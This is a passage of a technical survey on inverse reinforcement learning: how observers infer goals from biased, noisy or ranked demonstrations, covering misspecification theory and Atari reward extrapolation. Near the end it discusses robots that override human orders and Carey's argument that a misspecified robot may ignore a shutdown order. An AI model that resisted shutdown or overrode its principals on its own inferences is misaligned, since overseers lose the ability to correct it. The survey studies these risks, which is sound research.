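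Without the near-optimal start, joint training earned 2.6%, about as much as random rewards. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner, which earned 98%, predicted 26%. These accuracies are hard to interpret because several actions are often equally good, but they are still a clear reason not to judge an inferred goal by how well it predicts actions.

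### What the network's imprecision cost

The exact planner wrongly treats the five biased agents without noise as optimal, but it still earned 95% with them, only three points less than with the optimal agent. The network earned about ten points less than the exact planner even when the demonstrator was optimal. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using the network is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

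The exact planner did badly with most noisy agents because it cannot explain actions that an optimal agent would never take. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise, which would be the natural comparison for these agents. Shah told Filan that such a planner would do better than the network version of the Boltzmann assumption. The table therefore probably makes the learning methods look better than they should, at least for noisy demonstrators.

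The network is imprecise partly because it makes only ten updates, which Shah thought were too few to express optimal planning exactly. In the corridor example, a square eleven steps from the reward would still have a value of 0. Wherever the network plans differently from the demonstrator, the inferred rewards are distorted, because once the planner is fixed, the program can make the policies match only by changing the rewards.

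The biases may also have done little harm because a policy that goes to the best square and stays there earns nearly the maximum reward. If the demonstrator eventually gets there, an observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal can identify that square without understanding the route. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which the route matters.

Even a precise network would give the observer a planner she could not interpret. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, describe learned planners as the only close attempt to do without assumptions about the agent, but object that they are not interpretable. To help the graduate student, an observer would need to know whether he was impulsive or overconfident, and she could not learn that from thousands of network settings. Jarrett and colleagues prefer models with a few meaningful numbers,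 such as how optimistic someone's beliefs are, although this requires deciding in advance which numbers to include.

In the 2020 interview, Shah said that learning the biases had "only helped a little bit". Shah had also come to think better of the Boltzmann model, because it gives every action some probability and better actions more, although it would still misread systematic mistakes. The project had started from the idea that a very capable AI system would maximise a reward function learned from human behaviour. Shah was now fairly confident that this alone would not work, and did not expect the paper to matter for AI alignment. An AI system asked to design a city, for example, should learn what people want by reading, running surveys and checking its plans with them. Watching people attempt the task would teach it much less than a fifth of what it needed to know.

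### One policy instead of many separate slips

The Boltzmann model treats every mistake as a new accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, keep its exponential rule but apply it to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total discounted reward from following policy π. Better policies are more probable, but each person keeps the same policy, so their past mistakes help predict their future ones.

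Suppose a man walks to work on three mornings. Route B is worth 1 to him each time and route A is worth 0. He has one of three habits: he always takes A, always takes B, or tosses a coin each morning. Ignoring discounting, these habits are worth 0, 3 and 1.5 over the three mornings, so with β = 1 their probabilities are 4%, 79% and 18%. The table gives the probability that he takes the worse route, A, if he has taken it every morning so far.

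| Morning | Independent mistakes | One policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27% | 13% |
| Second | 27% | 65% |
| Third | 27% | 74% |

If his mistakes are independent, the observer learns nothing about the third morning from the first two. Under the policy rule, A is less likely at first, because a habit of taking A is three times as bad for him as a single slip. But after he has taken A once, the observer knows that he does not always take B, and expects to see A again.

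This could also keep an observer from becoming too sure of a wrong goal. In the first section, ten wet evenings on which the shopper went home made the odds 22,000 to 1 that he preferred the sofa. If every evening is wet, and he follows one policy throughout with a discount factor of 0.5 per evening, always going home is worth 4 to a man who prefers the sofa and 2 to a man who prefers the trip. Under the policy rule with β = 1, the odds then cannot exceed e², or 7.4 to 1, however long the observer watches. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit rises to the same 22,000 to 1, so the protection weakens as the man becomes more patient.

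There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a state and 1,000 random numbers and returns a probability for each action. Each set of random numbers gives a different policy, and the training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They then simulate 50,000 of these policies and train another network to predict each action from the actions before it.

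### Cooks who repeat their mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. Each recording lasted about three minutes, and the games took place in three kitchens. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to copy human behaviour from other recordings, even though the policy model had no data on human play before each game began. When a player repeated the same poor move, as happened in some situations, the policy model adjusted its predictions, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a move that the player did not make.

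This success is partly less impressive than it looks, because the player did nothing in most of the recorded steps and a model can score well by predicting inaction. A version without information about the game's goal did almost as well as the policy model until Laidlaw and Dragan excluded those steps. The Boltzmann model then also looked better than before, though still worse than the policy model. The policy model's most probable action was correct slightly less often than the most probable action of the network that copied people.

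Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial cooks to work with a simulated partner that imitated human play. Cooks trained with the policy model did better in all three kitchens than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Letting a cook remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference, even though memory should have helped if the advantage came from adapting to the partner's habits. They suggest that cooks with memory may be harder to train.

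All of these tests took the goal as known, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work. They argue that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour. That is a good reason to look for a better model, but a model that predicts behaviour better may not infer goals better. The gridworld program had 72% accuracy but obtained almost no reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the policy model also assumes the person's policy stays fixed. This limitation matters most for beginners.

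Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a simpler extension in which β varies with the state, so someone can be careful on a busy road and careless on an empty one. As in the shopper's case, care is hard to tell from strength of preference, but here the difficulty arises separately in every state. Lerner's solution is to compare several people who share a goal but are skilled at different things. The paper describes experiments to test this, but Lerner did not manage to run them.

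### From behaviour straight to rewards

Shah's programs had to learn a planner and then work backwards through it to infer the rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner. It trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so the network learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah's gridworlds, this method earned close to the maximum reward with all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat the known-rewards method with each. This suggests that the learned planner was the weak point and that the behaviour contained enough information to infer the rewards.

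Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the demonstrations showed the arm reaching towards the place where an object should go, but never picking the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. In a simpler task, the new method could learn from an arm that reached for the mirror image of its target. That arm resembles the anti-greedy Alice of the poker case, and the method can recognise its bias from the known rewards.

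The method needs a lot of this information. The main tests used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a version of the picking task with misleading demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the share of the distance closed from 78% to 2%. A simulator can supply the labels easily, but when the demonstrators are people, somebody has to find out what they really wanted in each task. The demonstrator must also make the same kinds of mistake in new tasks as in the training examples.

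The goals inferred in these experiments were correct, but the demonstrators were all simulated. Other models learn from large records of human behaviour, such as the Maia chess models, which predict moves well, but that is not evidence that an observer could recover what a player wants. Banerjee and colleagues, who also simulated the drivers in their study of attention, say that validation on human behaviour is an important next step.

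Some work with real people adjusts only β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) used simulations and a user study to compare ways of giving feedback, such as demonstrating a task or choosing between two options. Fitting β to people's behaviour for each kind of feedback improved the inferred rewards, even when people had systematic biases.

The same problem arises when developers train language models on human judgements. People compare two answers, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. Some methods lower β for comparisons that seem difficult, based on signs such as how long people take. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discounts the judgements of people who avoided the bias, and instead makes β depend on the particular response. It adds that the earlier studies did not check whether their adjustments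 reduced cognitive bias.

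## A model of the human that is slightly wrong

Even a good model of a demonstrator's mistakes is only approximate. An observer who knows that the diner is impatient may still misjudge how impatient he is, and a learned planner never exactly matches the real one. It therefore matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred goal. If such an error can reverse the goal, a better psychological model will not make IRL safe to rely on.

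Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this with simulated people in *Human irrationality*. Real people would have been hard to use because nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check it against the inferred one.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues start from the *Bellman equation*, the rule that value iteration applies in the gridworld case:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + γ · V(s′)]

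They produce each bias by changing one part of it, such as the transition probabilities T or the discount factor γ.

| Part | Replacement | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann average, which favours better actions | Random slips |
| T | Tⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 | Outcomes seem more certain than they are (n above 1) or less certain (n below 1) |
| T | T · exp(ω · value of the outcome), rescaled | Optimism (ω above 0) or pessimism (ω below 0) |
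| r | Logarithm of the gain or loss, with losses multiplied by c | Fear of losses, if c is large |
| Sum of present and future reward | The larger of the present reward and a mix of present and future | Only the best moment counts |
| γ | A smaller γ, or planning only h steps ahead | Short-sightedness |

The biases also include a version of hyperbolic discounting. Each bias has a number that sets its strength. For example, one bias distorts the person's belief about how often a step goes the intended way, and n sets its strength. If the true rate is 80%, the person believes it is 94% when n = 2 and 53% when n = 0.1.

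### Worse than no inference

Chan and colleagues tested an observer on twenty small random decision problems, in which she had to work out which of 64 reward functions a simulated person had. They scored her by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the true reward function, which penalises a confident mistake far more than an admission of ignorance. An observer who ignores the behaviour and thinks all 64 equally likely scores 4.16. They found that treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser can be worse than making no inference at all.

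For example, suppose a man can take a nearby reward worth 2 or walk on to another, which is worth either 1 or 4. He is too short-sighted to see the second reward, so he always takes the first. The observer initially thinks 1 and 4 are equally likely, which gives her a log loss of 0.69. She uses a Boltzmann model with β = 1, in which he would stop at the nearby reward 73% of the time if the other were worth 1 and 12% of the time if it were worth 4. When he stops there, she becomes 86% sure that the other is worth 1. Averaged over the two cases, her log loss rises to 1.06, and after three such walks it is 2.7. An observer who knew how far he could see would have learned nothing from his choices, and her log loss would have stayed at 0.69.

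The harm here comes from the observer's overconfidence. If she only had to name the more likely value, she would be right half the time, no worse than chance. This may partly explain why ignoring biases did so little harm in Shah and colleagues' gridworld experiments, which scored the resulting policy and not the observer's confidence.

An approximate model of the human's bias often worked better than the Boltzmann model. This was usually true when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength. It was also true when she confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future steeply.

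### What a bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that a biased person's goal can be easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, provided that the observer knows the bias exactly and has enough data. This was true at some strength of every bias they studied except the one that changes how people perceive gains and losses.

Suppose a man chooses between coffee and water every morning. Water is worth 0 to him, and coffee is worth 1, 2 or 3. If he never makes mistakes, he has coffee every morning in all three cases, so an observer can't tell from his choices how much he likes it. If he follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, he has water on about 27% of mornings if coffee is worth 1, 12% if it is worth 2 and 5% if it is worth 3. An observer can then tell the cases apart by counting the glasses of water.

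Chan and colleagues prove that this works for any number of possible values, but the proof assumes that the observer knows the man's exact probabilities. To tell a value of 9 from a value of 10, she would have to notice that he has water 12 times in 100,000 mornings instead of 5. She also has to know β, as in the shopper's case.

Other biases can make behaviour informative about rewards even when it isn't random. In one of the gridworlds, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole in the ice, and a closer reward is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner goes round the hole to the larger reward either way. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes to the closer reward if it is worth 1, so his route shows what the closer reward is worth.

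Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two slower ones. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up his speed. Without any evidence, her log loss would be 1.39. It was 1.38 for a driver who planned seven steps ahead, because he merged the same way whatever the weight. It fell to 0.82 for a driver who planned five steps ahead and to 0.69 for one who planned three. These short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The losses are what one would expect if one of the four weights led to overtaking for the five-step planner and two did for the three-step planner.

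A second method, which looks for a single best estimate of the rewards, also did better with the short-sighted drivers. The similarity between the inferred and true weights was 0.999 at three steps and 0.35 at seven, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true weights to avoid technical problems, so the 0.999 is weak evidence that it could have found them unaided.

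Biased people can be better teachers only if the observer needs to learn the rewards themselves, not just a policy to copy, and has an accurate model of their bias.

### A tiny error with a huge effect

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether improving an observer's model of a person always helps her infer his goal more accurately. They measured the model's error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If a man goes to the shop 73% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is about 0.014.

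Their first result is discouraging. Suppose a man sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a hidden number θ determines which settings he likes. If θ is close to 0, he likes low settings, and if it is close to 1, he likes high ones. The observer assumes that he follows the Boltzmann formula. He does, except that when θ is below 0.001, he is a billion times as likely as the formula predicts to choose a setting extremely close to 1.

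If that region is a trillionth of the dial wide, he still chooses it less than one time in a thousand, so the observer's model is almost perfect. But if she sees only one choice and it falls in this region, she concludes that θ is close to 1. By far the best explanation is that θ is close to 0, so she has made nearly the largest possible error about his goal.

Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any set of observations, as long as the actions vary continuously. However, the construction puts his odd habit exactly where the observations are, and the observer would also have to see him do something he does less than once in a thousand times. They consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right for a habit this strange.

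### When the error stays bounded

Their second result gives a condition under which this cannot happen. For any action, the logarithm of its probability must form a single peak as θ varies, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Then, on average over possible observations,

(error in θ)² ≤ (2/c) · (divergence between the person and the model)

Roughly, the condition means that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, raising θ further does not make it attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not make him switch to vanilla.

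Ordinary situations can break the condition. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares where going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. This could happen if the path up leads to two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, and another path leads to a prize worth 6. When the man goes up, the observer learns that θ is either low or high but cannot tell which. A slight error in her model of him could then move her estimate from low to high, or from high to low.

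The bound can also be very loose. For the coffee drinker with β = 1, the factor 2/c is about 10 if coffee is worth at most 1 to him, but about 300 if it could be worth up to 5. If it is worth 5, he almost never chooses water, so his choices reveal little about how much he likes coffee, and a small error in the model can change the estimate a lot.

Hong and colleagues also work out how much divergence a particular bias can cause. For a person with false beliefs about what his actions do, the bound is

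divergence ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max / (1 − γ)² · (error in his beliefs)

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. In their own gridworlds there are five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, so the formula multiplies the error in his beliefs by 100,000. It proves that a small enough error is harmless, but in practice no error would be small enough for the formula to promise anything useful.

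The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In the gridworlds, an agent could go past pools of lava to a distant goal or take a nearer reward of 1, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. As Hong and colleagues made the agent more short-sighted, or more confident that it would not slip, the error in the inferred value grew no faster than the divergence. They got similar results in a version of Lunar Lander where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad.

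Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, as if they had not allowed for gravity. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect player and mixed in more and more of the imitation. As the model improved, the error in the inferred position fell gradually.

This is good evidence that contrived cases like the dial are not typical. The test was fairly easy, though, because the observer had to infer only one number and her model improved in a straight line towards the correct model. A psychologist who replaces one theory with a better one may fix some errors and introduce others.

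### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors leave the inferred goal intact even in the worst case. Let f be the planner that the observer assumes, and let g be the person's real planner. If his reward function is R, she sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that explains it:

f(R′) = g(R)

Her model is *robust* to the error if every R′ she could find in this way is equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the machine can find a good policy but not the best one. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

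| The observer assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann choice | Any, if the person still chooses the best actions most often in every state | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (the 2010 method of Ziebart and colleagues) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

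The entry for Boltzmann choice and the best policies matches the chess example, where the model worked despite a blunder until the player made it more than half the time. The entry also gives a formal reason to prefer the Boltzmann model to assuming perfect choice.

The proof that a wrong β is harmless takes one line. If the person's real parameter is β′ and the observer assumes β, then

exp(β′ · Q) = exp(β · (β′/β) · Q)

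so she infers his rewards multiplied by β′/β. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies.

To show that no other error is harmless, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike only if three kinds of change can turn one into the other: reward shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Shaping and moving reward between outcomes have no effect on a Boltzmann policy. So if an error preserves the ranking, the person must behave like a Boltzmann chooser with rewards multiplied by a positive number, which is the same as having a different β. The same β has to apply in every state, so the result does not cover someone who is careful on a busy road and careless on an empty one.

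A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose a man can have coffee now, worth 4 to him, or wait two steps for a meal worth 10. His discount factor is 0.5, so the meal is worth 2.5 to him now and he usually takes the coffee. An observer who knows that β is 1 can tell from his choices that coffee leads by 1.5. If she wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9, she could conclude that coffee is worth 4 and the meal 3.1, because 4 − 0.81 × 3.1 is about 1.5. She would then bring him coffee even if the meal were ready at once. She could also conclude that coffee is worth −6.6 and the meal −10, which gives the same difference after discounting. If she later learned his real discount factor and planned for him with these negative values, she would make him wait for the meal.

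Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor, because reward shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if the observer and the human use the same one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 cannot rule out changes to the rewards that would alter the best policy at 0.5.

An observer's wrong beliefs about the environment cause a similar problem. If she thinks that a road never freezes, she can assign any reward to skidding on ice without changing how her model predicts the driver will behave. She therefore cannot correct that reward by watching the driver, but it matters when a machine that uses it drives on the road in winter.

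In their summary for general readers, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call the result about discounting somewhat surprising. Researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one a person used.

### How large an error is

In the 2022 results, two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so a nearly correct answer counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured how far apart two reward functions are. Their measure first removes differences that do not affect behaviour, such as those due to shaping, then rescales both reward functions to the same length and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies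 alike and 1 if they are exact opposites. Although this standard is more forgiving, Skalse and Abate still conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, but part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Suppose a man values tea at 0.01 more than juice. With β = 1, he chooses tea 50.25% of the time. If he preferred juice by the same amount, he would choose tea 49.75% of the time. An observer whose model is off by half a percentage point can therefore get his preference backwards. Hong and colleagues compare the rewards directly and count this as an error of only 0.02, while Skalse and Abate rescale the rewards first and count it as 1, the largest possible error.

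The smaller figure is more sensible for a machine that serves drinks, because the man barely cares. Skalse and Abate's measure is better if all that matters is which policies the machine will prefer, since it will serve juice every time however weak the inferred preference is. They also point out that doubling all rewards changes Hong and colleagues' distance but not which policy is best. They further criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and for not establishing how often the curvature condition holds in practice.

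The model can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues in which this mistake sometimes had a catastrophic effect on the inferred reward.

### An error that more demonstrations do not remove

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows why watching a person for longer does not make up for a poor model of them. The paper is mainly about learning a reward function that still works in new environments. The observer chooses the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a table, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

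The method first goes through the available environments in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often picked mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. Such a maze is still informative, because an expert who wanders at random shows that none of the squares he can reach is better than the others.

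For a new environment, the reward that a machine loses by relying on the inferred goal has three parts:

loss ≈ (estimation error) + (model error) + (what no environment revealed)

The estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so an error of 1 after ten demonstrations falls to about 0.1 after a hundred. The model error arises when the expert does not behave as the observer assumes, for instance because he is slightly mistaken about the task or more erratic than she thinks. It stays the same however many demonstrations she collects. The third part of the error concerns rewards that make no difference in any of the environments she has used, so only a new kind of environment can reduce it.

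Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is harmless if the inferred rewards are used only to rank policies, because it just multiplies the rewards by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Villin and colleagues count a wrong β as a model error because their machine keeps some randomness in its behavior, and its score includes a bonus for that randomness. If the inferred rewards are too large, the machine acts less randomly than it should. The bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in β, so it is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error.

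The result applies only to fairly mild errors. It assumes that a single reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. A pilot who has the buttons reversed may not meet this condition, since he could appear to want very different things in different environments. The experiments also used only simulated experts who behaved exactly as the method assumed, so they do not test the part of the theory about model error.

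### Language models as observers

A language model that helps someone write an email or plan a trip also has to guess what the person wants. Nobody has given it an explicit formula for human mistakes, but it may have picked up assumptions about them in training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this with a large set of human choices between gambles, which they asked models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus to predict or simulate. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, which says that people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to people's actual choices.

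Suppose a man takes $50 for certain over a 50% chance of $110. The gamble is worth $55 on average, but many people would make the same choice. An observer who expects him to maximise his average winnings will treat the choice as a mistake, or conclude that he wants something other than money.

Liu and colleagues also found that models and people drew very similar conclusions from other people's choices. People, too, tend to assume that others are rational. A language model can therefore seem to understand someone well, because it concludes what other people would, and still be wrong about them. The models in the study are now more than two years old, so newer ones may predict human choices better.

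### Acting on a model that may be wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that correctly infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. Doing what people say is the obvious precaution for a machine that cannot be sure of its model, but a machine that always does so gives up this advantage.

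For example, a man tells a kitchen robot every evening whether to make curry or soup. Curry is worth 1 more to him than soup, and his orders follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so he asks for curry 73% of the time. A robot that obeys each order therefore makes the dish he prefers 73% of the time. A robot that makes whichever dish he has ordered most often so far makes the one he prefers 82% of the time on the third evening, and almost always after a few months.

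Now suppose he prefers soup when it is cold, but the robot's model does not include the weather. After enough warm evenings, the robot treats every order for soup as a mistake and makes curry. The obedient robot would have done better. *Should Robots be Obedient?* finds that a robot tends to disobey too much when its model leaves out something the person cares about. Including irrelevant things is the safer error, because the robot then tends to obey more than it needs to.

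The paper also proposes a way to detect a flawed model. At the beginning, a robot has little evidence about the person apart from his orders, so it should nearly always obey. If it calculates early on that it should disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it should go back to following orders. This check would not help in the kitchen if the man bought the robot in summer, because the first cold evening would come after the robot had learned to expect curry.

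Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that such errors could also affect an order to shut down. A robot trying to satisfy someone's preferences has a reason to obey this order only if it gives the robot information about those preferences. If the designers made a mistake in the set of reward functions the robot considers, it may calculate that the person is wrong and keep running. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, carefully checked part of the program works correctly. This is a strong argument for treating shutdown differently from everyday orders, because unnecessary obedience usually does little harm, while wrongly ignoring a shutdown order could do a great deal.

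For everyday instructions, a robot can adjust its goal less when its model does not explain a person's behaviour. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied people who pushed a robot arm to correct its movements. If a push made little sense under any of the goals the robot was considering, the robot lowered its estimate of β for that push and changed its goal only slightly. In a user study, the robot learned fewer unintended lessons as a result. A low β normally means that the person is careless, but here it means that the model fits the push poorly. The method keeps the robot from drawing a wrong conclusion, but it does not identify what the model is missing. A designer would still have to add the weather to the kitchen robot's model, or the robot would have to ask the man why he wants soup.

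## Atari players of different skill, and learners who improve

The corrections described so far all need a description of the demonstrator's mistakes, and even a small error in that description can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Another approach compares demonstrations of different quality without describing the mistakes. If one player does badly and another slightly better, the difference between their games gives a clue to what both are trying to do, even if neither does it well.

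### Learning from ranked games

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried this on Atari games, a set of old home video games that researchers often use as tests. Their method is *trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation* (T-REX). It starts with recorded games that someone has ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives every screen s a reward r(s), and training adjusts the network until better games have higher totals. If game j ranks above game i, the network's probability for that order is

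P(j beats i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards of the two games. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to a choice between two games. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the sum of −log P over all ranked pairs.

In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall to knock out bricks. Suppose the player breaks two bricks in a poor game and five in a better one. If the network gives no reward for bricks, P is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If it gives 0.5 per brick, the totals are 1 and 2.5, P rises to 82% and the loss falls to 0.20. At −0.5 per brick, the loss would be 1.70. Training therefore raises the reward per brick. At 0.5 per brick, a game with thirty broken bricks gets a total of 15, although the training data included no such game. A second program then learns by trial and error to collect this reward. Maximum entropy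 IRL would instead match the average of the two games and produce a player that breaks three or four bricks.

Brown and colleagues took twelve games of each title, played by a program at different stages of its training, and ranked them by their real scores. They hid the score from the network and trained it mostly on pairs of short clips, because twelve full games make only 66 pairs. The table shows the best of three training runs for each title.

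| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Space Invaders, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with all the aliens destroyed, which no demonstration had shown.

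Brown and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots that had to run as far as possible, and it worked on most of them. A two-legged runner learned to cover 46.9 units of distance from demonstrations that covered at most 12.5, though it still crawled as the demonstrators did, but faster. A one-legged hopper covered 15.1 units from demonstrations of at most 3.7, close to the 15.9 covered by a program trained on the true reward. But a four-legged robot covered only 7 units from demonstrations of up to 55.

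When trained on recordings of human beginners, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, where, as in Hero, the player must navigate a maze while balancing several aims.

### What a ranking leaves open

The better Breakout game probably also lasted longer. If it lasted 50 seconds and the poor one 20, a reward of 0.05 per second gives the same totals of 2.5 and 1, and so the same loss. The ranking therefore fits both rewards equally well, but a program that maximizes the per-second reward would keep the ball in play without aiming for bricks.

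This happened in Pong, where the network learned to reward long, close games. The resulting score of −2 still beat the best demonstration, so a better score does not prove that the observer has found the right goal. Q*bert is a more extreme example. The learned reward matched the real score poorly on new games, yet the program scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. So Q*bert's result, the most impressive in the table, is weak evidence that T-REX inferred the goal. Variety among the demonstrations matters as well as their number. For example, a long game with few bricks broken, ranked near the bottom, would help to separate survival from success.

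Whoever makes the ranking decides what counts as better. If someone reversed the Breakout ranking, the same training would produce a reward function that penalizes breaking bricks. A ranking is therefore a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs, and here it came from the game's score.

People can supply the ranking too. Brown and colleagues showed online workers pairs of games with a short description of the goal. Depending on the game, the majority agreed with the real scores on between 59% and 88% of the pairs. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games out of eight, but on Enduro, where agreement was 59%, it scored almost nothing. These workers had been told the goal; where people disagree about the goal itself, a majority vote would determine whose goal the program learns.

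### Rankings made from noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for the human ranking with a method called *disturbance-based reward extrapolation* (D-REX). D-REX first trains a program to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy play with different amounts of noise. At 25% noise, for example, the copy takes a random action a quarter of the time. D-REX ranks games with less noise above games with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX. Events that become rarer as the noise increases are probably ones the demonstrator wanted, while events that stay equally common probably do not matter.

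For the Atari tests, D-REX used ten demonstrations to generate 100 ranked games at five noise levels. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, two of which used simulated robots. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. Simply rewarding every moment of play worked better than D-REX in that game.

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the new policy must outperform the demonstrator:

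(best possible reward − demonstrator's reward) > e + 2δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and e measures how much the new policy differs from the best one in how often it encounters the features that the reward depends on. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one. Small reward errors add up when γ is close to 1, so if γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the last term is 2.

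D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that noise makes him worse. Brown and colleagues checked this for their demonstrators, which were partly trained programs, and found that scores fell fairly steadily as the noise increased. But noise would help the pilot who has the buttons reversed, because he steers towards the wrong pad 88% of the time and random presses would do so only half the time. D-REX would still rank his noisier flights lower, and would infer that he wants the pad he keeps landing on by mistake. The method can therefore correct for a lack of skill, but not for a systematic error that makes someone do worse than chance.

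Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, criticised D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. Take three games with 0%, 1% and 100% noise and total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the part of the loss that depends on r₂ is

log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

which is smallest when r₂ lies exactly halfway between the other two. The answer would be the same if the middle game had 50% noise, although a player who slips once in a hundred moves is usually almost as good as one who never slips.

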